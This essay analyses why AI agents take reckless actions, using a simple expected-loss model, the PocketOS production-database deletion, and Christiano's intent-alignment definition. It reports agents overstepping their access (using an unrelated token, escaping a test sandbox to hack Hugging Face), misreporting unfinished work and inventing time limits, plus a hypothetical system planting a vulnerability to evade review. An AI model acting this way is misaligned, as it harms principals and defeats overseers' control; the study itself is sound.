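# Wrong probabilities, wrong stakes or wrong values: three sources of reckless action by AI agents

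## Three ways an AI agent can come to take a risk it should not

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on behalf of a person or an organization, its principal. Most agents today are large language models with access to software tools, which they use to run commands, edit files, send messages and make requests to other companies' systems. Agents sometimes expose the principal to a risk far out of proportion to any possible gain. An agent may do so because it underestimates how likely the harm is, underestimates how bad the harm would be, or gives the principal's loss too little weight when it chooses. The damage can be identical in all three cases, but only the third is plainly misalignment, in the broad sense that the agent pursues something other than what its principal wants. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a mistaken belief can be misalignment too, and about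 whether an observer could tell a mistaken belief from a lack of care.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent working for the company deleted its production database, which held its customers' live data, along with the backups on the same storage volume. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what is known about the agent's conduct comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

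By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. For that it needed an access token, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that the company had no idea it could also delete production volumes. The agent sent one request, Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation, and the database was gone in nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could recover at the time was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping rental businesses rebuild their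 bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails as their customers arrived to pick up cars.

Railway confirms the core of this. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's product notes of May 1 (Railway, 2026) repeat the point and give the incident as the reason for a new 48-hour period in which customers can undo such deletions.

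The accounts differ on two points. Crane writes that the volume's backups were destroyed with the data, and cites a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. Crane also complains that every Railway token carries full permissions, whereas Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and concedes only that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both men have an interest in their version, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was defending his employer's product. Railway eventually recovered the database, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), whose reporter had seen no statement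 from Cursor or Anthropic.

The press coverage adds little, since both Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* rely on Crane's post. The post includes the command the agent ran and the explanation it wrote afterwards at Crane's request, but not the text it generated while deciding what to do. At least three different accounts of why the agent ran the command are consistent with this evidence.

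In one possible explanation, the agent believed the volume was part of the staging environment, so deleting it could hurt nobody. This fits what the agent wrote to Crane, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's later account of its reasons may not match what caused the action. Abdelwahab leans towards the same explanation. He writes that agents often do not know that production and staging mean different things, or misunderstand the difference, and can send a destructive request without registering that a business depends on the volume. He is describing agents in general and cites nothing from this agent's logs.

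Or suppose the agent did allow for a real chance of hitting live data, but assumed that a backup would restore it. A short outage is a far smaller loss than three months of reservations. The assumption would have been easy to make, because people expect a backup to survive the loss of what it backs up. Railway also kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, and only deletion requests sent by programs took effect at once. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this difference to a customer who had lost a volume on April 13, and quoted the technical documentation's warning of permanent deletion. The PocketOS agent could have looked this up, but by its own later explanation it did not.

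Another possibility is that the agent had a fair idea of how likely the damage was and how bad it would be, but went ahead because completing the task counted for more in its choice than PocketOS's data or PocketOS's right to decide about it. The agent's conduct supports this reading. It went looking for a credential outside its task, used a token that PocketOS had made for another purpose, and asked nobody. In its explanation, it quoted a written rule against destructive or irreversible git commands (git is the tool programmers use to track changes to code) unless the user explicitly requests them. Crane confirms that this is consistent with Cursor's standard instructions and his own project's rules. However, the rule covers git commands, and the agent sent a request to a hosting company, so it broke the rule's evident purpose but not its wording. A firm belief that the volume was a disposable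 test copy would also explain most of this conduct, since people who are sure they are deleting scratch files don't usually ask first.

*Incident 1469*, the case's entry in the public AI Incident Database, carries the labels "lack of capability or robustness" and "unintentional". The labels in effect attribute the action to a mistaken belief rather than a lack of care, but an automatic classifier assigned them, and the entry gives no evidence about why the agent acted. The same question arises with another company's agent, Claude Code. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that it had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized.

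### When a risk is worth taking

Some simple arithmetic makes the difference between the three stories exact. Suppose that an agent takes a risky action when

b > w × p × L

and otherwise declines. Here b is the benefit that the action would bring, in dollars. The probability of harm, p, is how likely the agent takes it to be that the action will cause the harm in question. The stakes, L, are how large the agent takes the loss to the principal to be if the harm occurs. The weight, w, is how much a dollar of the principal's loss counts in the agent's choice, relative to a dollar of benefit from the task. The right value of w is 1.

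When w is 1 and the agent has p and L right, the right-hand side is the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is what the principal would lose per action, on average, over a long run of such actions. L is the loss as the principal would value it, so if losing $100,000 would close a firm with thin reserves, L should be higher than $100,000. Saying that an agent "believes" that p is low or "cares" too little is shorthand for the values that go into its choice, and implies nothing about whether the software has experiences. Whether a language model contains anything that works like these three quantities is an open empirical question.

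Suppose an agent is stuck on a task, and deleting a volume would let it continue and save its principal $50 worth of work. There is a 2% chance that the volume holds live data, and losing that data would cost the principal $100,000. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the corresponding ones for PocketOS.) The expected loss is 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000, forty times the benefit. An agent with the right values would not delete the volume. The table shows what happens when some of the values are wrong and the benefit stays at $50.

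| The agent's values | w | p | L | w × p × L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 0.02 | $100,000 | $2,000 | declines |
| Probability 50 times too low | 1 | 0.0004 | $100,000 | $40 | acts |
| Stakes 50 times too low | 1 | 0.02 | $2,000 | $40 | acts |
| Weight 50 times too low | 0.02 | 0.02 | $100,000 | $40 | acts |
| Each of the three 4 times too low | 0.25 | 0.005 | $25,000 | $31.25 | acts |

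The agent that underestimates the probability thinks the deletion is almost certainly safe. The agent that underestimates the stakes recognizes the 2% chance but expects a minor loss instead of a disastrous one. The agent that gives the loss too little weight has both the probability and the stakes right, but counts each dollar its principal would lose as two cents. All three count the expected loss as $40, so they delete the volume to gain $50.

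The bottom row is arguably the more realistic one. An error by a factof 50 is gross, and one would hope to notice it in testing, but an error by a factor of 4 is less remarkable. If one of the values is 4 times too low, the product falls from $2,000 to $500, and if two are, it falls to $125. The agent still declines in both cases. The product drops below $50 only if the errors multiplied together exceed 40, which happens when all three values are 4 times too low, since 4 × 4 × 4 is 64. So it may be a mistake to look for a single error at PocketOS. An agent that thought live data rather unlikely, backups rather likely and its principal's permission rather unimportant could have taken the same action without being badly wrong about any of them.

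An agent's probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events occur. For example, about 2% of the actions to which a calibrated agent assigns a 2% chance of harm do harm. The agent in the second row is miscalibrated. It would expect 4 disasters in 10,000 deletions like this one, but there would be about 200. Its principal would save $500,000 worth of work and lose $20 million.

But calibration can only be judged over many cases, and people usually have a single incident to go on. If the true probability of harm is 2%, 49 in 50 deletions will go well on average, and the agent will look quick and resourceful each time. A deletion that destroys live data is some evidence that harm was likelier than the agent estimated, but only if someone knows the estimate, which the incident doesn't reveal. Nor does the outcome settle whether the action was a bad risk, which depends on the expected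 loss at the time. PocketOS recovered its data within days, but that doesn't make the deletion a better decision.

### What "reckless" means

People tend to call actions like these reckless, which in law describes the state of mind behind an action. Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for state criminal statutes, recklessness means that a person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligence means that the person should be aware of such a risk but is not. Both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, but only recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

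Whether a risk is "unjustifiable" depends partly on its benefit. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a statute modelled on the Code, describes recklessness as "the conscious disregard of a known risk" but makes an exception for substantial risks that serve a proper purpose, using surgery as the example. In surgery, p and L may both be large, but b is also large.

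The legal definitions classify the agents in the table differently. The agent whose weight is too low is reckless in the legal sense, because it knows the risk and goes ahead. The agent whose probability is too low is at most negligent, and it is not even negligent if nothing available to it would have corrected the figure. The agent whose stakes are too low is harder to classify, because it knows that it is risking something but not how much. Legal writers have argued over a similar human case, in which a person knows that an act is dangerous but never thinks through which harms it might cause. A lawyer would therefore want to know how the PocketOS agent judged and weighed the risk before calling it reckless.

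Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the document of test results that accompanied the model in April, opens its alignment chapter with a list of rare "reckless" actions, nearly all of them by earlier versions of the model. In one case, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations on the server, for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. In another, while preparing code-related material for a colleague inside the company, the model posted it on a public web page against the user's intent. Anthropic explains that it uses "recklessness" somewhat loosely, as shorthand for cases in which the model appears to ignore common-sense or explicitly stated safety constraints, and does not generally mean the term to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning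 and risk assessment.

The caution in the footnote seems right, because the incidents are as ambiguous as the one at PocketOS. The model that took down the evaluations may have expected its command to stop only one job. It may have thought the other jobs would be easy to rerun, though the card describes them as costly, or it may have cared little about other people's work. The warnings make a mistake harder to excuse but do not rule one out, since an agent told to be careful may still not know what its command will affect. Developers can also look for evidence beyond behavior. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports signs inside the model that it is aware such actions are transgressive.

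The looser use of "reckless" is better for comparing explanations, because people can agree that an action was reckless before they agree on why the agent took it. From here on, a reckless action is one whose expected loss to the principal plainly exceeds its benefit, whatever led the agent to take it. All the agents in the table that delete the volume act recklessly in this sense, including those a court would call negligent. The definition leaves out close calls, and it may also leave out some of what Anthropic has in mind, such as an agent that ignores a stated rule when almost nothing is at stake.

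### What counts as misalignment, and who could tell

There is little dispute that wrong values count as misalignment, but usage is inconsistent for wrong beliefs about probabilities or stakes. The AI Incident Database's classifier put the PocketOS deletion under missing capability. In the Mythos Preview card, however, Anthropic writes of models that "act on misaligned intentions" and gives "misaligned internal drives" and "dangerous misunderstandings of user requests" as two origins of those intentions. By that wording, an agent that honestly misunderstood a request could count as misaligned.

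The distinction matters because, if errors about p and L are plain ignorance, one might expect more capable models to make fewer of them, whereas greater competence gives no obvious reason for w to rise. But fewer errors need not mean less damage. Anthropic compares its model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs. If an agent misjudges risks half as often but works on systems where the true loss is ten times as large, its principal is worse off.

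It also matters whether anyone can tell the three errors apart by watching what an agent does, because the remedies differ. Suppose each agent in the table is told before it acts that the volume has a 2% chance of holding live data and that the loss would be $100,000. The agents that had the probability or the stakes wrong now calculate an expected loss of $2,000 and decline. The agent that gives the loss a weight of 0.02 already had both figures right, so it still arrives at $40 and deletes the volume. Railway offers sets of instructions that teach agents what an environment is and what to check before deploying, and Abdelwahab recommends them so that agents don't have to guess. Such instructions can help an agent that guesses badly, but they would not make an indifferent agent give the loss more weight.

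Other measures work whatever the cause. If a 48-hour undo period cuts the true loss in the example from $100,000 to $2,000, the expected loss falls to $40, and deleting the volume to gain $50 is no longer reckless for anyone. Crane's demands are mostly of this sort: confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens with narrower powers, and backups stored away from the data they protect. A company can adopt all of these without learning why its agent acted as it did. But they protect only against harms that somebody has foreseen, and agents are meant to work in situations that nobody has fully anticipated. Before giving an agent wider access, a principal would want to know whether someone who sees only its choices can work out which of p, L and w is wrong.

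## The view that only giving the principal too little weight is misalignment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. In Filan and Christiano (2021), a podcast interview, he called this property intent alignment and added that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want. The definition does not require the system to succeed, so an agent that destroys its principal's database out of honest ignorance is not misaligned, though it may be unfit for the job.

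### Trying and knowing

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not realize that the employer would mind. Learning more about the world or the employer would make the assistant better but not more aligned, because Christiano uses "aligned" to describe motives, not knowledge or ability.

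An assistant can also be mistaken about what its employer wants. Suppose it goes out to buy apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. If we describe the assistant's aim as "what my employer wants" (the de dicto reading), it has the right aim and is failing at it. If we describe the aim as "buy apples" (the de re reading), the aim itself is wrong. Christiano's definition uses the de dicto reading, so he counts the assistant as aligned. He thinks a de re definition would be defensible. He originally argued against it partly because it includes many less urgent problems, but he withdrew that argument after a critic complained that his definition seemed to settle research priorities in advance. He kept the distinction because he thinks the problems are different and people should be able to discuss them separately.

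On this view, an agent that takes a risk when b > w × p × L is mistaken if w is 1 but it has p or L wrong, and misaligned if w is too low. The fit isn't perfect, because w comes in degrees and it is unclear whether an agent with a weight of 0.9 is "trying" to do what its principal wants. Christiano himself calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. One cannot infer an agent's aim just from what its training rewarded. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but few people try to have as many children as they can.

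### Different remedies, different futures

The main argument for this view is practical. Correct figures would stop the agents in the earlier table that had only the probability or the stakes wrong, but not the one that had only the weight wrong. To improve an agent's estimates lasting beyond a single case, a developer can score its probability estimates against what happened and teach it what its principal has and values. To correct the weight, the developer has to change what the agent aims at, which probably means finding out what in its training produced that aim.

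Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar division in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which groups the risks of advanced AI by the countermeasures they call for. They call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake when the system doesn't realize it is causing harm. One of their examples of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so a major part of their remedy is to make systems more capable. They also recommend separate checks on the agent's actions, gradual deployment, and keeping the agent out of settings where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic. Against misalignment, they recommend better oversight in training and, in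 case that fails, security measures that treat the AI as a company would treat an insider it does not trust.

They draw the line slightly differently from Christiano. They measure harm against the developer's intent, whereas his definition refers to whoever the agent works for, and they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include some convenient false beliefs that training can produce. They also doubt that mistakes alone would often cause severe harm, but by "severe harm" they mean harm to humanity as a whole. Losing a company's database is far less serious than that, so a business like PocketOS can take little comfort from their doubt.

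The case also rests on what happens as agents improve. Suppose that an agent's estimates of p and L gradually become correct. In the end it takes a risk only when

p × L < b / w

so it accepts up to 1/w dollars of expected loss for each dollar of benefit. When w is 1, the limit is one dollar, and the agent no longer does anything reckless. When w is 0.02, the limit is $50, and it stays there however much the agent learns. Meanwhile, a more capable agent has more actions open to it, including some with much larger losses.

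A misaligned system may also get better at avoiding notice. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system whose developers reward it for how many of its code changes go live. The system learns to take shortcuts where human reviewers are unlikely to spot them. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and less oversight, which it uses to plant a vulnerability that later lets it release code without review. This system's knowledge of its reviewers makes it more dangerous, whereas a well-meaning system could use the same knowledge to help them by pointing out what they were about to miss.

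Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives a further reason to expect the two to diverge. He calls an agent corrigible if, among other things, it keeps people informed, helps them find and fix their mistakes in building it, and leaves them in control. An agent doesn't need to know a person well to predict that she wants its off switch to work and doesn't want it to lie to her. It could get these preferences right while being wrong about many others, so she would have the chance to correct the rest. Christiano expects such an agent to predict her better as it gets smarter, and to want any agents it builds to share her preferences, including the ones it hasn't yet understood. But an agent that works from a distorted version of her preferences would tend to pass the distortion on, and the distortion might grow.

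Christiano calls the essay "rambling" and the picture a simplification, and he argues for it informally, without experiments. His point about prediction mostly concerns situations like those in the agent's training, and he sets aside how reliable its predictions would be elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic researcher, worries that a system that accepts correction while it is less intelligent than humans might behave quite differently once it reconsiders the idea after becoming more intelligent. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the agent reasons and would not be a rule that it re-examines, but neither position seems decisive.

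The remedies also overlap more than the argument implies, because correct information can prevent a reckless action even when the agent gives its principal too little weight. In the earlier table, one agent's probability, stakes and weight were each 4 times too low. If it is told the correct probability and stakes, it counts the $2,000 expected loss as $500 and no longer deletes the volume to gain $50. Its weight is still 4 times too low, so it would still accept $4 of expected loss per dollar of benefit. The argument from remedies is most convincing for agents whose weight is very low, which are also the agents one would most want a special word for.

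### The deleted photographs

Misjudged stakes are the hardest of the three sources to classify, because the term "stakes" covers both a fact about the world and a fact about the principal's values. Suppose a woman asks an agent to free up space on her computer, and it deletes a folder of old photographs, the only ones she has of her late mother, because it takes them for clutter.

The agent may have believed that the folder held duplicates and that the originals were safe in an online album. In that case, it made an ordinary factual mistake about what would be lost.

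The agent may instead have known that these were the only copies but misjudged how much she would mind. The pictures were blurred and she had not opened the folder in six years, so it mistakenly concluded that she didn't value them. Christiano's definition treats this mistake the same way as the one about the apples, because the agent was trying to do what she wanted but was wrong about what that was.

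In a third version, the agent knew that there were no other copies and that she would be distraught. It deleted the folder anyway, because it gave her distress too little weight compared with finishing the job. By Christiano's definition, only this agent is misaligned.

People could say that any of the three agents "didn't see how bad it was", whether it didn't know what it was destroying, didn't know what that meant to somebody, or knew both and wasn't moved. The agent's own words might not show which of these was true. If it had written "these files are clutter" before deleting them, it may have been predicting that she would call them clutter, which is a mistake about her. Or it may have applied its own standard, on which old blurred pictures are worthless, and never considered hers. An agent that substitutes its own valuation for its principal's is not trying to do what she wants, even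 if it sincerely thinks the pictures are worthless.

Many people would object that the intent view is too generous in excusing mistakes about values, because they would call an AI with a wrong idea of what humans value misaligned. The intent view has a fair answer in the photograph case. The agent lacked only a fact about the woman's feelings, and she could have prevented the deletion with one sentence about her mother.

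The answer is less convincing when the agent's error about the principal's wishes is fundamental. An agent might infer what she wants from her past behavior by such a poor method that it pursues something unrelated to her wishes. It would be odd to say that this agent is still trying to help her. The natural test is whether the agent would revise its view of her wishes if she objected. If nothing she said could change that view, it would work just like a goal of the agent's own, and calling it a belief about her wishes would explain nothing. This test keeps the definition usable, but it makes alignment depend on what the agent would do in conversations that may never happen.

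### Agents that complete the task and ignore the rest

A different objection starts from agents that seem to be trying very hard. In a July 2026 essay for *The Guardian*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe agents that complete a task in ways nobody wanted. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* gives two hypothetical examples, an agent that saves money on a phone plan by canceling it and one that books a flight by hacking the airline's website. Their real case is an OpenAI test of hacking ability, in which the AI escaped its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. They write of a single model, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe several agents that coordinated the attack over several days. Schneier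 and Raghavan see no malice in this, and write that the AI "was trying to do what it had been asked".

If giving the principal enough weight were sufficient for intent alignment, an agent that broke into another company's servers to do well on a test would count as aligned. This can't be right, because we wouldn't call a human assistant well-meaning if they eagerly ran every errand but harmed everything else their employer cared about.

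Defenders of the intent view can reply that what someone asks for can differ from what they want. OpenAI asked for a high score, but it wanted to learn how well the AI could hack within the test, and it did not want a break-in at Hugging Face. If the AI could predict that OpenAI would object and went ahead anyway, it was not trying to do what OpenAI wanted, however hard it worked on the task. If it could not predict the objection, it made a mistake, though a surprising one for a system capable of the attack. On this reply, Christiano's definition is more demanding than it first appears, because "what the principal wants" includes everything the principal wants but nobody thinks to put in an instruction.

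*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), published in IEEE Spectrum the same month, compares such agents to the wish-granting genies of folklore and distinguishes two kinds. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, takes the request literally and returns something the user never intended. A "golem" genie does what the user meant but harms everything nearby in the process. Either kind of behavior can come from a mistake or from indifference. For example, an agent that cancels the phone plan, as a Dionysus would, may know that its user wants a working phone, while a golem may not realize that it is doing any harm.

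The same essay calls these agents "indifferent to the gap between what we tell them and what we mean", which sounds like giving the principal too little weight. In September, however, Schneier and Raghavan argued in *AIs as Modern Genies* that AI still lacks a grasp of the unstated context that makes a request sensible, which is a lack of competence. If that is the better description, most of this behavior would be mistakes under the intent view, and it should become less common as models come to understand people better.

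One of the September essay's cases shows a limit of the intent view. An agent got its user into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations. The loss fell on strangers, so it counts toward L only to the extent that the user would mind. If the user was delighted, the agent was intent-aligned and still did something wrong. Schneier and Raghavan could still fault the agent, since they propose judging it by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Their standard is easier to apply because nobody has to know the agent's motives, but it groups honest misreadings with indifference, so it gives a developer less guidance on what to fix.

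The remaining case is an agent that neither foresees an objection nor looks for one. Christiano answers that an aligned agent also tries to find out what its principal wants. It decides whether to ask by estimating how important the matter is to her, how sure it already is of what she wants, and how much the question would annoy her. It can get these estimates wrong too, so a failure to ask may be an honest mistake.

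Some invented figures for the photographs illustrate this. Suppose freeing the space is worth $20 to the woman, and stopping to ask would cost her $5 in delay. There is a 5% chance that she treasures the pictures, in which case losing them would be as bad for her as losing $5,000. An agent that asks will delete them only if she says she doesn't want them. Leaving the folder alone is worth $0. The table gives the value of each option as the agent would calculate it.

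| Agent | Delete without asking | Ask first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values correct | $20 − $250 = −$230 | 0.95 × $20 − $5 = $14 | asks |
| Thinks the chance is 0.1% | $20 − $5 = $15 | 0.999 × $20 − $5 = $14.98 | deletes |
| Gives her loss a weight of 0.02 | $20 − 0.02 × $250 = $15 | 0.95 × $20 − $5 = $14 | deletes |

The agent in the middle row would have asked if it had known there was a 5% chance that she treasured the photographs. The agent in the bottom row knew this but thought asking wasn't worth the delay. Christiano's definition clearly distinguishes the two, but in either case the woman would see only that her photographs were gone and the agent hadn't asked.

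## The view that false beliefs about harm can be misalignment too

Suppose an agent deletes somebody's photographs because it wrongly thinks she doesn't want them. Training may have rewarded the agent for holding that belief, the belief may be one that no evidence would change, or the agent may have kept it only by skipping an easy check. In all these cases p or L is wrong and w may be exactly 1. The intent view counts each case as an honest mistake because it ignores why the agent held the belief, which seems too generous.

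### Training can reward convenient beliefs

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, a person or program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The scorer can check what the agent produced, but usually not whether its beliefs were accurate.

Suppose, for example, that a fifth of an agent's solutions contain a serious fault. The scorer gives 85 points to work that comes with a warning. Work without one gets 0 points if the scorer finds a fault and 100 if it doesn't. If the scorer finds every fault, giving no warning earns 80 points on average, so training favors warnings. If it finds only half of them, giving no warning earns 90, so training favors that instead. An agent that sincerely believes its work is sound never gives a warning, so a scorer that misses half the faults also rewards that belief, although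 it is wrong a fifth of the time.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes behavior that may result from such training. He had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS agent. He writes that on large or hard-to-check tasks, they often left out parts of the work, claimed to have finished, and played down problems in their summaries.

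In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so that he could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't build the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, and in its summary the model called the result an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Another time, an AI ran a script for setting up new machines. The script failed with error messages, but the AI reported that the task was done.

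To prevent this, Greenblatt told the models to overcome their bias towards stopping early, gave them a checklist, and blocked them from finishing until they declared it complete. They sometimes declared it complete when it wasn't. When a second AI pointed out missing parts, the AI doing the work often cited time limits that did not exist. He had to close one loophole after another, which would be surprising if the models had merely lacked a fact.

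He suggests that models like these are "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that they try to look as if they performed well on many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check work in training. He thinks most of the behavior comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, aided by motivated reasoning and made-up justifications. He does not think the models have a coherent hidden goal or sabotage anything on purpose.

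If he is right, convenient beliefs about harm could be among those habits. Suppose an agent wants a storage volume out of its way and assumes that it holds only test data. When told that there is a 2% chance of live data, the agent assumes that a backup exists. When told that there is no backup, it assumes that customers could easily re-enter their bookings. Its weight may be 1 throughout, but its estimates of p and L always shift to keep w × p × L below the $50 benefit. Giving this agent the missing facts does little because it fits its estimates to the conclusion it has already reached.

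Greenblatt's evidence for anything this strong is limited. It consists of his own observations as an experienced user, with few counts, on tasks he chose to be near the limit of what the models could do. Most of it concerns misleading reports rather than destructive actions. He does mention models that use access keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to succeed, which Anthropic calls "overeagerness". But he has seen only a little of this himself, and he is guessing that it has a similar cause.

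When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed its full instructions, it typically answered right away that it had not. This suggests that the accurate belief was available all along. If so, the model didn't have a convenient false belief and just failed to act on a true one. Greenblatt is unsure how available the accurate belief was. He also concedes that for many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability, and that more capable models might stop making some of these errors.

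Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that within a year the behavior will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually gone. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what good work looks like. That would fit the idea that training rewards work that looks good when nobody can check whether it is good, but ordinary incompetence should also last longest on the hardest tasks. The direction of the errors is better evidence. Greenblatt virtually never sees a model say that it may have done a job badly, whereas an agent that was only ignorant should sometimes raise doubts about work that was fine. Even this isn't conclusive, because an assistant that was overconfident but not disloyal would err in the same direction.

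### Incompetence and wrong goals

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay in the newsletter Thing of Things, makes a broader claim. Its main example is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone would be incapable if it shot the child because it can't aim properly or can't interpret what its camera shows. But it might instead have learned to shoot people with hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and none of the civilians did, and the child was wearing one. The essay calls this misalignment, and points out that better aim would make this drone more dangerous, whereas a drone with bad aim kills people only by coincidence.

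The essay attributes several familiar failures of language models to what training rewards. Models make up facts because training rewards lucky guesses and gives no credit for admitting ignorance. They flatter users because human raters prefer agreement. The essay notes that Claude Code is capable of not deleting important files. When a coding agent does delete them, this is often because it learned in training to make the tests pass, not necessarily to write the code that the user wants.

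But an agent can be able to leave a file alone without knowing that it should. The essay itself grants that even if Claude Code is sincerely trying to do what the user wants, it may not understand that the user doesn't want certain files deleted. So a deletion like the one at PocketOS could still have either explanation.

The drone's behavior is ambiguous too. The drone may aim to shoot people with hats, or it may aim to shoot soldiers and believe that anyone with a hat is a soldier. The same training pictures could produce either drone, and both would shoot the child. If someone could tell them that the child was a civilian, only the drone that aims to shoot soldiers would hold its fire.

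One reader commented that the essay never clearly defines misalignment, and asked why any departure from ideal behavior, even an ordinary software bug, wouldn't count. To this reader, the concept had seemed useful because it identified a new kind of failure, in which a machine behaves as if it were actively hostile. The objection is fair, because the essay applies the word very broadly. It is weaker against Greenblatt's narrower claim, which concerns behavior that ordinary bugs don't show, such as inventing a time limit when a reviewer finds a problem.

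Defenders of the intent view have a good reply to the argument from training. If training has made an agent pursue the appearance of success, its aim is wrong, which they already call misalignment, and the convenient belief is only a symptom. If the agent has merely learned something false from training, as a student might from a bad textbook, it has made a mistake and should drop the belief once somebody corrects it. The computer scientist Anca Dragan makes a similar distinction in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, where she lists accidents, in which an AI causes a bad outcome "not on purpose", separately from what she calls optimized misalignment.

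The reply seems right about what to call these agents, but accepting it means we can no longer infer that an agent's aims were fine from the fact that it acted on a false belief. Good judgment on other occasions wouldn't be much reassurance either. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses AIs that pursue whatever made them do well in training, a motive that Greenblatt compares to apparent-success-seeking. It attributes much of the risk to AIs that are only partly like this and otherwise benign. Such an agent might estimate risks accurately until an accurate estimate would stop it from finishing its task.

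### A false belief can survive accurate evidence

A belief can also be hard to correct without any motive behind it. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how, using a theory that economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed for people who learn from experience but have the wrong picture of the world.

The agent in their model has a fixed set of world models it can consider. It acts, sees what happens, and adopts whichever world model in the set fits the results best. Then it takes the best action according to that world model. If the true world model is not in the set, the agent can't arrive at it however much it sees.

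Their example of a risky choice is an agent that can either act honestly for a modest, certain payoff or attempt a deception that pays well unless someone detects it. The same mathematics covers the deletion of a storage volume. Let S be the value of the risky action if it goes well, F its value if it causes harm, and H the value of declining, where S is greater than H and H is greater than F. If the agent thinks the probability of harm is p, the risky action is worth (1 − p) × S + p × F to it. This equals H when p is at the critical level

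p* = (S − H) / (S − F)

The agent takes the risk if it thinks p is below this level and declines if it thinks p is above it.

In the earlier example, deleting the volume gains $50 if all goes well and loses a net $99,950 if it destroys live data. Declining gains and loses nothing. The critical level of risk is therefore 50 / 100,000, or 0.05%. The true risk is 2%, forty times as high, so the agent should decline.

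Now suppose the agent can only consider risks between 0.01% and 0.04%. All of these are below the critical level of 0.05%, so it deletes the volume. Over many deletions, it destroys live data 2% of the time. The agent learns from this, but it can only move its estimate to the closest figure in its range, 0.04%. (Xu and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities match the real ones.) That is still below the critical level, so the agent deletes the next volume too. It would do the same if the true risk were 10% or even 50%.

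The table compares this agent with two others that have different ranges. The ranges are invented but correspond to the three cases in the main theorem.

| Risks the agent can entertain | What it would learn from deleting | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.04% | 0.04% | always deletes |
| 0.01% to 1% | 1% | can settle on declining, but deletions may recur |
| 1% to 5% | 2% | always declines |

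The agent in the middle row is only partly safe. If it deletes volumes, it learns to stop. But while it declines to delete them, it gets no new evidence about the risk. Nothing would then contradict a more optimistic estimate, and the theorem doesn't rule out further deletions.

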